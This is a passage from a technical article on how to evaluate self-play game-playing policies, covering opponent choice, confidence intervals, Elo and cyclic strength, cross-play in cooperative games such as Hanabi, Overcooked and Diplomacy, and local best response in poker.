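| Scripted players | Nothing learned | Often weak, and they do not adapt |
| People | Nothing learned | Few games, and very uneven skill |

A player that moves at random is completely independent of the tested policy, but beating it proves almost nothing because it is so weak. A useful set of opponents therefore includes some that are independent and some that are strong.

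Several papers from 2026 draw conclusions about generality from only part of this range. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots in four contests, including sumo between four-legged "ants" and boxing between humanoids, to discover movements that people could then control with a few buttons. Each final policy played 1,000 games against each of its own earlier checkpoints, and the results were averaged over three training runs. The final policies won or drew more than half of their games against every checkpoint. In boxing, the final policy won more than 80% of its games against every earlier version.

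Rho and colleagues infer that training improved the policy against the whole pool of opponents and did not overfit to one checkpoint. The matches support that narrow claim, but they provide little evidence about other opponents because the learner had trained against checkpoints from this same pool. The 50% threshold is also easy to pass when draws count as wins. If two identical players draw 40% of their games, each wins 30% and scores 70% on this measure.

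The same researchers also had four people play five sumo games each against the final policy, and the people won two of the 20. The project's interface lets a person steer a robot by choosing among the skills that self-play discovered. If the four played this way, they could use only movements from the policy's own training, so they were less independent of the policy than human opponents usually are.

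Big 2 is a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) tested self-play policies against three scripted opponents, which were a player that plays at random, one that always plays its weakest legal cards, and a "Smart" player with rules for saving good combinations. The tested policy took one seat and three copies of the same scripted player took the others, so a policy as strong as its opponents would win 25% of games. The best policy won 90.1% of games against the random player, 64.8% against the weakest-card player and 43.5% against the Smart player.

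Patwa concludes that self-play is "not merely overfitting to a single opponent distribution" and that the policies learned transferable strategies. The three scripted players were outside the self-play training, so matches against them are better evidence than matches against old checkpoints. However, they follow fixed rules and never look for a weakness, and Patwa leaves cross-play between independently trained agents to future work. The scripted players were also not completely held out, even though the network never trained against them, because Patwa compared three settings of the entropy coefficient by their results against these players and kept the best for the later experiments.

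*ShuttleArena*, Peize Ding's badminton project, compares two separate training runs, only one of which used a rule that gives the player separate credit for where it moves after each shot. Checkpoints from both runs played a shared pool of opponents drawn from the two, so each policy faced some opponents from outside its own history. Ding's main results table covers only matches among 30 checkpoints of a single run.

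Rudolph and colleagues matched policies from all seven of their learning algorithms against each other and against a near-equilibrium policy from a conventional solver, with each policy moving first half the time. Their software calculates the average result of each match exactly, so luck does not affect it. But they warn against relying on matches alone, because hidden-information games often contain cycles that make it hard to say which policy is stronger. Papers also choose different opponents, so readers cannot compare match results across papers.

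Human opponents are harder to organise than programs, but unlike scripted opponents, they can notice a weakness and try to exploit it again. At least one volunteer team that played OpenAI Five won more than once.

### How many games are enough?

A policy that loses none of 50 games against a held-out opponent could still have a true loss rate of about 7%. At a loss rate of 7.1%, the chance of playing 50 games without a loss is 0.929⁵⁰, or about 2.5%. A two-sided 95% confidence interval excludes only the loss rates that would make a result this good less than 2.5% likely, so it runs from zero to about 7%.

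| Games played | Margin of error near a 50% win rate | Highest loss rate consistent with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 7.1% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 0.04% |

The margin of error on a win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. When a policy loses no games, the upper confidence limit on its loss rate shrinks faster, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of games.

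Many published differences are smaller than these margins. *ShuttleArena* uses 200 rallies for each cell, which Ding notes gives an uncertainty of about seven points, so a player with a 55% win rate in one cell could easily be the weaker one. In Patwa's experiments, training against the current policy led to a 43.5% win rate against the Smart player, compared with 40.6% for training against saved checkpoints. With 1,000 games for each, the margin on the difference is about four points, so the 2.9-point gap may be chance. The four people who played the sumo robot won two of 20 games, which is consistent with a true win rate between about 1% and 32%. Even that range is too narrow if some of them were much better players than others.

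Playing more games reduces the uncertainty about one pair of policies but gives no information about how another training run would turn out. Of Ding's two badminton runs, the one with the extra credit rule had a win rate 9 to 25 points higher against shared opponents after 3.2 million training steps, according to a 95% interval from resampling the rallies. This is good evidence that one network was better than the other, but weaker evidence for the rule, because each side had only one run and the better one may have had a lucky seed. Ding repeated the training with five seeds for another comparison in the same paper, between two ways of choosing training opponents.

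The games must also differ from one another. If both programs are deterministic and the game has no element of chance, 50 games from the same starting position will be identical. Varying the opening position solves this.

Picking the worst result from many matchups tends to overstate how badly the policy does in that matchup. If a policy plays 200 games against each of 20 opponents that are exactly as strong as it is, its lowest win rate will be about 43% on average, purely by chance. A tester who finds a bad matchup should replay it with new games before using the result as a lower bound on exploitability.

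### What a rating hides

A table of 30 policies has 435 different pairings, which is too many to take in, so researchers usually summarise it with ratings. The best-known system is *Elo*, which was developed for chess. It gives each player one number, and predicts the result of a match from the difference between two numbers:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

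A 100-point lead in Elo rating means an expected win rate of about 64%. After each game, a player's rating changes by 16 or 32 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. A player whose results match the predictions keeps the same rating on average.

The Elo formula works only if strength is transitive. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Each player wins half of its games, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts 50% for every match. Each prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and the error can't be detected from the ratings alone.

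Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem splits a game into a transitive part and a cyclic part. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) works out a simple version for a finite table of results.

1. Turn each win rate p into *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). A 70% win rate becomes 0.85, 30% becomes −0.85, and 50% becomes 0.
2. Average each player's row, counting 0 for the player against itself. This average is the player's rating on the log-odds scale.
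3. Subtract one rating from the other to get the rating part of each match.
4. Whatever is left over is the cyclic part.

In the 70% example, every row contains 0.85, −0.85 and 0, so every rating is zero and the whole table is cyclic. Most real tables combine differences in ratings with a cyclic part. Suppose A gets somewhat better and C somewhat worse, while the cycle remains.

| Match | True win rate | Log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part | Win rate from the rating part alone |
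|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 76% | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 57% |
| B against C | 76% | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 57% |
| C against A | 56% | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.85 | 35% |

A now has the highest rating in the table and C the lowest, yet C beats A more often than not. Anyone who chose a policy by rating would pick A without learning about this weakness.

The cyclic part can be large. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), it has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 degrees of freedom for m players. For the 30 checkpoints in the badminton table, that is 406 of the 435 independent numbers, and the ratings account for the other 29. Many of the 406 may be close to zero. Ding uses the ratings only as a summary and reads the full table for particular matchups, some of which suggest cycles.

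A nonzero cyclic part doesn't prove that a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. The order is consistent, but Elo requires A's advantages to add up, so A would have to beat C about 84% of the time. The split above therefore leaves a cyclic part of 0.28 in every match, even though there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games as transitive but "not additive", and proposes splitting the log-odds table without forcing the transitive part to be an Elo rating. The simplest check for a cycle is to look for three players that beat one another in a circle, with enough games to be sure of each result.

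Such cycles have turned up among strong programs. Balduzzi and colleagues used published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the rival program Zen to compare Elo with mElo, an extension that gives each player two extra numbers to describe cyclic interactions. One AlphaGo version used only its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used only its policy network, which suggests moves.

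| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. mElo, the extended system, predicted all three correctly, but it had more adjustable parameters and seems to have been tested on the same results it was fitted to. The comparison is therefore evidence that a single rating was not enough, but weaker evidence that mElo would predict new matches well.

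### Ratings depend on who else is in the table

According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), an Elo rating measures skill relative to a given pool of players. Changing the pool can therefore change the ranking, even when no player has changed. For example, suppose an exact copy of B joins the three players who each beat the next 70% of the time. A now usually beats two of its three opponents. If everyone plays everyone equally often, A's rating settles about 35 points above B's and 70 points above C's. Elo then predicts that A will beat C 60% of the time, but A actually wins only 30% of their games.

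This can easily happen in self-play research because a training run saves many similar checkpoints. A policy that beats one style of play will look much stronger if the table contains 20 checkpoints with that style.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to solve this problem. It treats the table as a game in which two imaginary players each secretly choose a policy, and the payoff is the log-odds that one chosen policy beats the other. A Nash equilibrium of this game gives a probability of choosing each policy. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. Each policy's score is its average log-odds of winning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.

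The equilibrium for the three-player cycle gives each policy a probability of one third, and all three score zero. Adding a copy of B leaves A and C with a third each and splits the remaining third between the two copies of B, so every policy still scores zero. A weak policy that loses to all the others gets a probability of zero, so adding any number of such policies doesn't raise the others' scores.

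The method gives all the probability to a policy that beats every other, even by a tiny margin, and the scores of the rest then depend only on their results against that policy. With more than two players, as in Big 2, finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, as *On the Limitations of Elo* also points out. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a stand-in for the "best agent", which may not exist in a game with cycles. The most important limit is that the equilibrium covers only the policies in the table, so a new opponent could still beat every policy it favours.

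### Do cycles fade among strong players?

Cycles would matter less if they mostly involved weak players. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, claim that this is roughly true of real games. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among players of that skill. The top is widest in the middle and narrows as skill rises.

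Part of the claim follows from the definition of an equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game, nobody beats an equilibrium policy on average, so no cycle of wins can pass through it. The definition doesn't determine how quickly cycles disappear as players get stronger. To measure this, Czarnecki and colleagues compute the Nash equilibrium of a table of players and put the players that the equilibrium plays with positive probability into the top layer. They then remove those players and repeat with the rest. Larger layers indicate more cycling. They report the spinning-top shape in nine games.

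If the claim holds for a game, self-play should eventually get past most of the cycles, and a single rating should describe the strongest policies fairly well. But the layers can contain only the players that someone put in the table. Small top layers could mean that strong play has few cycles, or that nobody has trained the opponents that would complete more cycles. Go provides some evidence for the second explanation, since programs trained only to beat one superhuman program can do so while losing to amateurs.

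### What a match against a near-perfect opponent misses

Training runs that use the same algorithm can share a serious weakness that does not show up in matches between them, even when the results are perfectly consistent. If every run of a method for rock-paper-scissors ends up always playing rock, cross-play between the runs produces only draws, equal ratings and no cycles, but an opponent who plays paper wins every round. Adding more seeds of the same method would not reveal the weakness.

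A much stronger opponent doesn't necessarily help measure exploitability, as Timbers and colleagues showed in Leduc hold'em. They trained a policy with A2C, a policy-gradient method, and played it against a policy trained with 1,000 iterations of CFR+, a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. The CFR+ policy was close to perfect, with an exploitability of about 0.00001, and won an average of 0.72 chips a game from the A2C policy over 1,024 games.

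The game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The A2C policy's NashConv was 4.78, so a best response would win 2.39 chips a game from it. The policy was slightly easier to exploit than one that chose its actions at random, which had a NashConv of 4.74. The near-perfect opponent won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

In liar's dice, CFR+ won 0.655 a game from an A2C policy with a NashConv of 1.58, more than four-fifths of what a best response would have won. The A2C policy was slightly more exploitable than random play, whose NashConv was 1.56. The match exposed most of the weakness in this game but less than a third of it in the other, and match results alone could not have shown this difference. Like Cepheus, the CFR+ policy profits only from mistakes that its opponent makes in normal play.

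The A2C result is good evidence about matches as a way to measure exploitability, but weaker evidence about self-play. Timbers and colleagues trained the policy with the default settings of OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games. They give the length of training as 100,000 episodes in one place and 100,000 steps in another, and they do not name the training opponent. They also say they had no reason to expect a strong policy. Default settings usually reward randomness too little for hidden-information games, so a better-tuned version might have done far better.

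Matches and exploitability can rank training methods in opposite orders. Lanctot and colleagues compared their methods, PSRO and DCH, with NFSP in Leduc hold'em. They played all three against a fixed set of opponents: a random player, a policy from 500 rounds of CFR, and a version of that policy that always takes its most likely action. PSRO and DCH won more from these opponents than NFSP did, but in the two-player game NFSP ended with lower exploitability. They suggest that PSRO and DCH had learned to recognise and exploit the flaws of weaker players, and may have given up some safety to do so. Which method looks better depends on whether the policy will face opponents like those in the test or an opponent that has studied it.

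## Cross-play when the players share some or all of their goals

In a zero-sum game, the opponent who does the most damage to a policy is also playing as well as possible. This stops being true when the players share a reward. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, two to five players share one score. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team uses a limited number of hints about each other's hands to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that misplays three cards usually scores zero. The most damaging partner plays cards out of order until the game ends. No policy can prevent this, so in the worst case a beginner and a near-perfect player both score about zero.

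NashConv does not show whether a policy will work with a new partner. It is zero for any two partners when neither can gain by changing policy alone. Two drivers who both keep left have a NashConv of zero, and so do two who both keep right, but a driver from one pair will crash when meeting a driver from the other. Cross-play tests for such mismatches directly, so it has become the main measure for games with shared goals. The proportional loss also works well in these games, because two mismatched partners both score less.

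### How partners settle on private conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. A self-play run quickly settles on some lever, depending on its random starting weights, and then scores 1 every time. Two separate runs usually settle on different levers, so their players score only 0.1 on average when paired with each other.

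Now suppose one of the levers pays only 0.9. Policies trained by self-play avoid it because every other lever pays more. But strangers have no way to agree on one of the nine identical levers, so if they choose among those, they match a ninth of the time and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one both can single out, so it is their best choice.

Hanabi offers many more such arbitrary choices, because a hint can carry a meaning beyond its literal content. Each code works between the players that developed it, but it can fail with others. One self-play policy that Hu and colleagues studied hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

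### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues try to prevent these codes by using the game's *symmetries*, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Swapping the names of the colours in Hanabi is a symmetry, because no rule treats red differently from blue. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the two players use policies π¹ and π². Self-play maximises J directly, while Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = average over all symmetries φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

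Here φ(π²) is the partner's policy with the labels swapped according to φ. In Hanabi, training works as follows.

1. Before each game, draw a random relabelling of the colours separately for each player.
2. Let each player see the cards and give hints in its own labels, while the program translates between them. One player's red may be the other's green.
3. Update the network as in ordinary self-play.

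A code such as "red means play your newest card" now fails in training, because the partner sees a different colour each time. Relabelling doesn't change the literal content of a hint, that certain cards share a colour. Hu and colleagues also prove that if one player uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than use it too, provided the strangers share only the description of the game.

They tested the idea with twelve networks for each training method, using four network designs and three seeds. Each pair of networks played 10,000 games. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method for Hanabi, and some versions also trained the networks to predict whether their own cards were playable.

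| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16, so they give no hint that one method's policies can barely play with each other.

Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on the symmetries it is given. One network in the experiment used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. The method needs a list of the symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) trains agents to discover usable ones.

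Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play policy and one with a published self-play policy, and both policies faced the same set of shuffled decks. Teams that made a third mistake kept the points they had already earned. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play policy and 9.15 with the self-play policy. On the same deck, the Other-Play team scored higher 15 times, lower three times and the same twice.

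That self-play policy scored 20.99 in cross-play with policies that differed only in their random seed, so it was not a weak baseline. But it scored less than half of that with people, so cross-play between seeds had made it look far more adaptable than it was.

### Closing the gap between seeds

Raising the entropy coefficient, which sets the reward for randomness, can also make separate training runs agree, and it is a much simpler change than Other-Play. Rudolph and colleagues found that a larger coefficient made self-play policies less exploitable in zero-sum games. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that it also helped players from different runs cooperate. They trained Hanabi players with ordinary PPO, then had each player always take its most likely action in the test games.

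| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by a quarter of a point and raised the cross-play score by almost 24 points. Tuning the coefficient by self-play score would have selected the setting that did far worse in cross-play every time. The two-player result beat the previous best cross-play score, 24.30, which came from a method designed for coordination. Each row is based on only four or five training runs, but the differences are very large.

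An arbitrary code starts with a chance preference. If one player happens to favour a certain hint, the partner learns to respond to it, which strengthens the preference. A strong reward for randomness (entropy) prevents this by keeping equivalent choices equally likely. Forkel and colleagues prove that when this reward is above some threshold, learning from any starting point ends at the same policy, which treats symmetrical choices alike. The proof covers an idealised learner that takes infinitely small steps and stores a separate entry for every situation. They withdrew a version for ordinary step sizes after finding a mistake in it.

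The entropy coefficient needed to make separate runs agree can be too high for useful cooperation. In one example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, lose points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play develops a code with the light and scores 10, but two runs with opposite codes score −10 together. When the penalty for showing the animal is 3, players from different runs can safely score 7 that way, and high-entropy training finds this solution. When the penalty is 8, they could still score 2, but high-entropy training leads Alice to end the game for 1 point, because a partner who acts partly at random is too unreliable to justify the penalty. The same problem appeared in Yokai, a larger cooperative game, where the runs agreed only once the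 entropy coefficient was so high that they learned almost nothing.

### Strangers who trained differently

Cross-play between seeds of one program tests a policy with only a narrow range of unfamiliar partners. Two companies implementing the same method would also choose different network sizes, learning rates and other details. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated this by training 22 variants of Other-Play on Yokai, with eight seeds each. They discarded the 11 variants that played badly with themselves. Among the rest, partners from the same variant scored 4.89 on average and partners from different variants scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

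This is encouraging for tests that vary only the seed, but it covers one game and one training method, and one research team produced all the variants. It also doesn't show how well policies perform with partners who learned in a completely different way.

People are the most important partners of this kind, but testing with them is expensive. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues therefore built stand-ins for human Hanabi players in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They trained networks to imitate more than 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website, then improved them with self-play while penalising departures from the imitated style. The resulting stand-ins predicted human moves almost as well as networks trained only to imitate. Outside researchers can play 1,000 registered games with the stand-ins but cannot download them, which makes it harder to train a policy to fit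 the test.

| Two-player method | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Training with an imitation of people | 19.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 |
| The stand-ins with themselves | 22.76 |

The Other-Play policy had a median score of 19, well above its average of 13.91, so many games went well but others scored far lower. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced the strongest method in the table. It trains a policy to interpret a partner's actions as if a fixed, simple policy had chosen them, so a hint cannot acquire a secret meaning. Further rounds of training then develop conventions, starting from that shared interpretation.

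The stand-ins are a better test than a policy trained from another seed, but they learned from players on one website who follow the same family of conventions. A policy could score well with them and still confuse a beginner. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested whether scores with the stand-ins match scores with real people.

### Overcooked

The other player's mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the program chooses a branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it chooses a branch worth 8 if the human plays perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1. A policy that expects perfect play can only benefit from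 errors in the first game, but has no protection against them in the second.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it for 20 points. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train an imitation of human play that agents could practise with, and the other half to train a separate imitation that served as the held-out partner.

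Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the held-out partner, where they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The held-out partner was itself a clumsy imitation of people, which lowered the best possible score. To estimate that score, the researchers trained an agent with the held-out partner, and the self-play agents scored far below that agent. Agents trained with the other imitation model came closer.

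The same pattern was weaker in games with real people. Agents that had practised with the imitation did better than self-play agents in most kitchens, but the advantage was statistically significant in only some of them. People differed considerably from the imitation, so a weaker effect is unsurprising.

### Finding bad partners without sabotage

Matches with a few chosen partners can miss a weakness, just as matches with a few chosen opponents can in zero-sum games. Training a partner to minimise the tested policy's score does not solve this, because the partner learns to sabotage the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a game where two players collect coloured coins and score when their colours match. The partner learned to collect no coins, so every tested policy scored exactly zero, however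 good it was.

Lauffer and colleagues propose restricting the adversary to policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner. This small game shows the effect. Both players receive the number in the cell.

| Tested policy | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the tested policy always plays A, an unrestricted adversary plays E. The restriction rules out E, because E is not the best response to any partner, but allows D, which is the best response to B. The adversary therefore plays D, which usefully shows that the tested policy fails with a sensible partner who expected B. Mixing A and B equally would guarantee 0.5 against any sensible partner.

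Their algorithm, rational policy gradient, enforces the restriction with an extra network called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to earn a high score, with the manipulator as its partner. The algorithm adjusts the manipulator so that the habits the adversary learns from it work badly with the tested policy. The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the tested policy, so that it does not fail merely because that policy is unfamiliar.

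In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, a self-play policy scored 240 with itself and 4.6 with an adversary trained in this way. At 20 points a soup, these scores equal twelve soups a game and about one soup every four or five games. The self-play policy always moved around its partner clockwise. The adversary had learned to move anticlockwise, which works just as well with a partner who does the same, so the two cooks blocked each other.

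The search can miss real weaknesses. In the coin game, a self-play policy averaged 0.98 in training and 0.96 against this kind of adversary. Lauffer and colleagues then used a variant that looks for partners with whom a third policy does well and the tested policy does badly, and the same policy scored 0.16. A low score therefore means there is a real problem, but a high score may only mean that the search failed. The researchers also have no proof that the algorithm always produces sensible partners.

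Their Overcooked results also show that agreement between seeds can be misleading. In a kitchen where one cook must pass onions to the other, self-play runs with a high entropy coefficient mostly agreed with one another but could not work at all with runs that used a lower one. Testing only within either group would not have revealed this.

### Teams that cannot change their minds together

Many games combine cooperation within a team and competition between teams. Exploitability makes sense again at the level of the team, but only if the whole opposing team can change its policy at once. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictitious Cross-Play*, show why with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Each player secretly picks 0 or 1. Following their worked example, two 0s make rock, one of each makes paper and two 1s make scissors. (Their written rules swap paper and scissors.)

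Suppose all four players always pick 1, so both teams play scissors and draw. A player who switches to 0 alone changes the team's move to paper, which loses to scissors. No player can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium among the four players, and their NashConv is zero. But if both teammates switch, they play rock and win every round. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, self-play and fictitious self-play both reached the all-scissors policy and stayed there. The convergence guarantee for fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games does not hold when each side contains several separate learners.

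They also analyse a game between two teams of N players in which the team with more 1s normally wins, but a team whose members all pick 0 beats any other combination. A player benefits from picking 0 only when every teammate also picks it. In a team of eleven that starts out choosing at random, a player's ten teammates all pick 0 about once in a thousand rounds, which is too rare to outweigh the usual advantage of picking 1. Xu and colleagues prove that for a broad class of self-play methods, the probability of missing the best team policy from a random start approaches certainty exponentially fast as teams grow.

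The trap also appears with neural networks. In a three-against-three battle on a grid, self-play agents learned to stay at the edge of the map and never advance, since an agent that advances alone faces three enemies. Xu and colleagues trained opposing teams to beat the finished policies, which gives a lower bound on team exploitability. The bound was 28.7 for self-play, 21.2 for fictitious self-play and 10.6 for their own method, fictitious cross-play. Their method trains a second group of policies, each trained as a team against fixed past versions of the main policy, and then trains the main policy against them.

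Policies can also perform much worse when separated from the players they trained with. In self-play with more than two players, regret-minimising methods are guaranteed to reach only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players may rely on coordinating their actions. Suppose two teammates each go left or right, and score if they choose the same side and an opponent guesses the other. In training, both may go left for a while and then both go right, so they always match and win half the time. Each teammate's average policy is to go left half the time. If they play these averages independently, they match only half the time and win a quarter of their games. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, prove that self-play policies have limited vulnerability to new opponents if the game nearly breaks down into separate two-player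 contests and meets a stability condition. Most games with alliances do not have this structure.

### Seven-player Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe, and no-press Diplomacy is the version without conversation. Players still need allies, because an attack often succeeds only if another unit supports that exact move. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained for this game entirely by self-play. The researchers tested it by seating one copy of one program with six copies of another. Equal players would each average a seventh of the available score, or 14.3%.

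| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, run 1 | DORA, run 2 | 7.5% |
| DORA, run 2 | DORA, run 1 | 3.2% |

Two runs of the same method each did badly when playing alone among copies of the other. A difference in strength could explain only one of these results, so each run more likely developed its own way of cooperating, which shut out the other. Results therefore depend heavily on which agent holds most of the seats. With six DORAs and one SearchBot at the table, DORA looks far stronger, but a lone DORA among six SearchBots scores below average.

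Bakhtin and colleagues also started self-play from a network trained on human games, and used it to suggest moves throughout training. The resulting program scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA. Starting from human games had led it to conventions that suited opponents with similar habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) went further by adding a penalty during self-play for straying from human behaviour.

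The two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, has no alliances. DORA averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games of it, or 78% after a correction for luck. Removing alliances solved the problem of incompatible conventions, but the policy was still exploitable in the ordinary sense, since an opponent trained only to beat it won 90.5% of the time.

### Driving in unfamiliar simulators

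Road users share some goals, such as avoiding crashes, but they also compete for gaps in the traffic. Driving is the strongest case for self-play outside games. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in their own simulator, Gigaflow, without any human driving data. They then tested that single policy on three benchmarks built by other groups: CARLA, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It beat the best previous result on each, although the earlier leaders had trained specifically for that benchmark.

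The benchmarks played no part in training, so this result is evidence that the policy copes with new roads, new software and new traffic. It does not test the worst case, because the cars in such benchmarks generally follow simple rules or replay recorded journeys, and none of them searches for situations that the policy handles badly. The result is also not evidence for plain self-play, because training gave the simulated drivers widely varying rewards, so the policy met many driving styles. *TerraZero* (2026) attributes the policy's robustness to self-play combined with randomised simulation conditions.

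*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies without the varied rewards, using ordinary self-play for 100 billion steps. It measured how often they caused collisions, both among cars driven by self-play policies and among cars that follow a standard rule-based model. The collision rates differed between the two kinds of traffic, and longer training did not eliminate the difference.

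Another group used ideas from Gigaflow to train policies for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that these policies negotiated intersections without collisions in constructed tests but fell short of Gigaflow's results on CARLA and Waymax, a simulator for the Waymo data. This was probably in part because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

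## Estimating exploitability in poker with a simple search

Two-player poker has no shared goals, so exploitability is a sensible measure again, but no-limit hold'em is too large for an exact calculation. For years researchers could only play no-limit programs against each other. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response* (LBR), a search program that takes little computation. LBR plays ordinary hands against the tested policy, knows the policy's action probabilities, and chooses each move by looking one step ahead. Its average winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

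### How the search chooses a move

In hold'em, each player holds two private cards. A hand has four rounds of betting, with three shared cards turned up before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A player who faces no bet can decline to bet, which is called checking. If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the better hand wins the pot.

1. At the start of a hand, the search gives equal probability to every pair of cards the tested policy could hold. A full deck has 1,326 pairs, and the search rules out any that contain its own cards.
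2. Whenever the policy acts, the search multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the policy would take that action with that pair. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.
3. On its own turn, the search works out its chance of winning if both players check to the end. It does this by running through every way the remaining shared cards could fall.
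4. For each bet it could make, the search looks up how often the policy would fold each pair. This gives the overall chance of a fold and the chance of winning against the pairs that stay in.
5. The search takes the action with the highest value, or folds if every other action has a negative value.

Let P be the pot, c the amount needed to call, and b the size of a bet on top of that. Let w be the chance of winning now, f the chance that the policy folds to the bet, and w′ the chance of winning if it doesn't. Folding is worth zero, and the other values are

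call (or check) = w·P − (1 − w)·c

bet = f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + b) − (1 − w′)·(c + b)]

In an invented example from the last round, the pot is 10 big blinds. The search's hand beats all of the policy's weak hands and loses to all of its strong ones, and strong and weak hands are equally likely. The policy then checks, which it does with 20% of its strong hands and 80% of its weak ones. The weights become 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for strong hands and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for weak ones, so the probability that the policy has a strong hand is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

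Suppose the policy never folds a strong hand, but folds half of its weak hands to a bet of 10 big blinds and 90% of them to a bet of 50.

| Action | Chance of a fold | Chance of winning otherwise | Value in big blinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | – | 80% | 8 |
| Bet 10 | 40% | 67% | 10 |
| Bet 50 | 72% | 29% | 2 |

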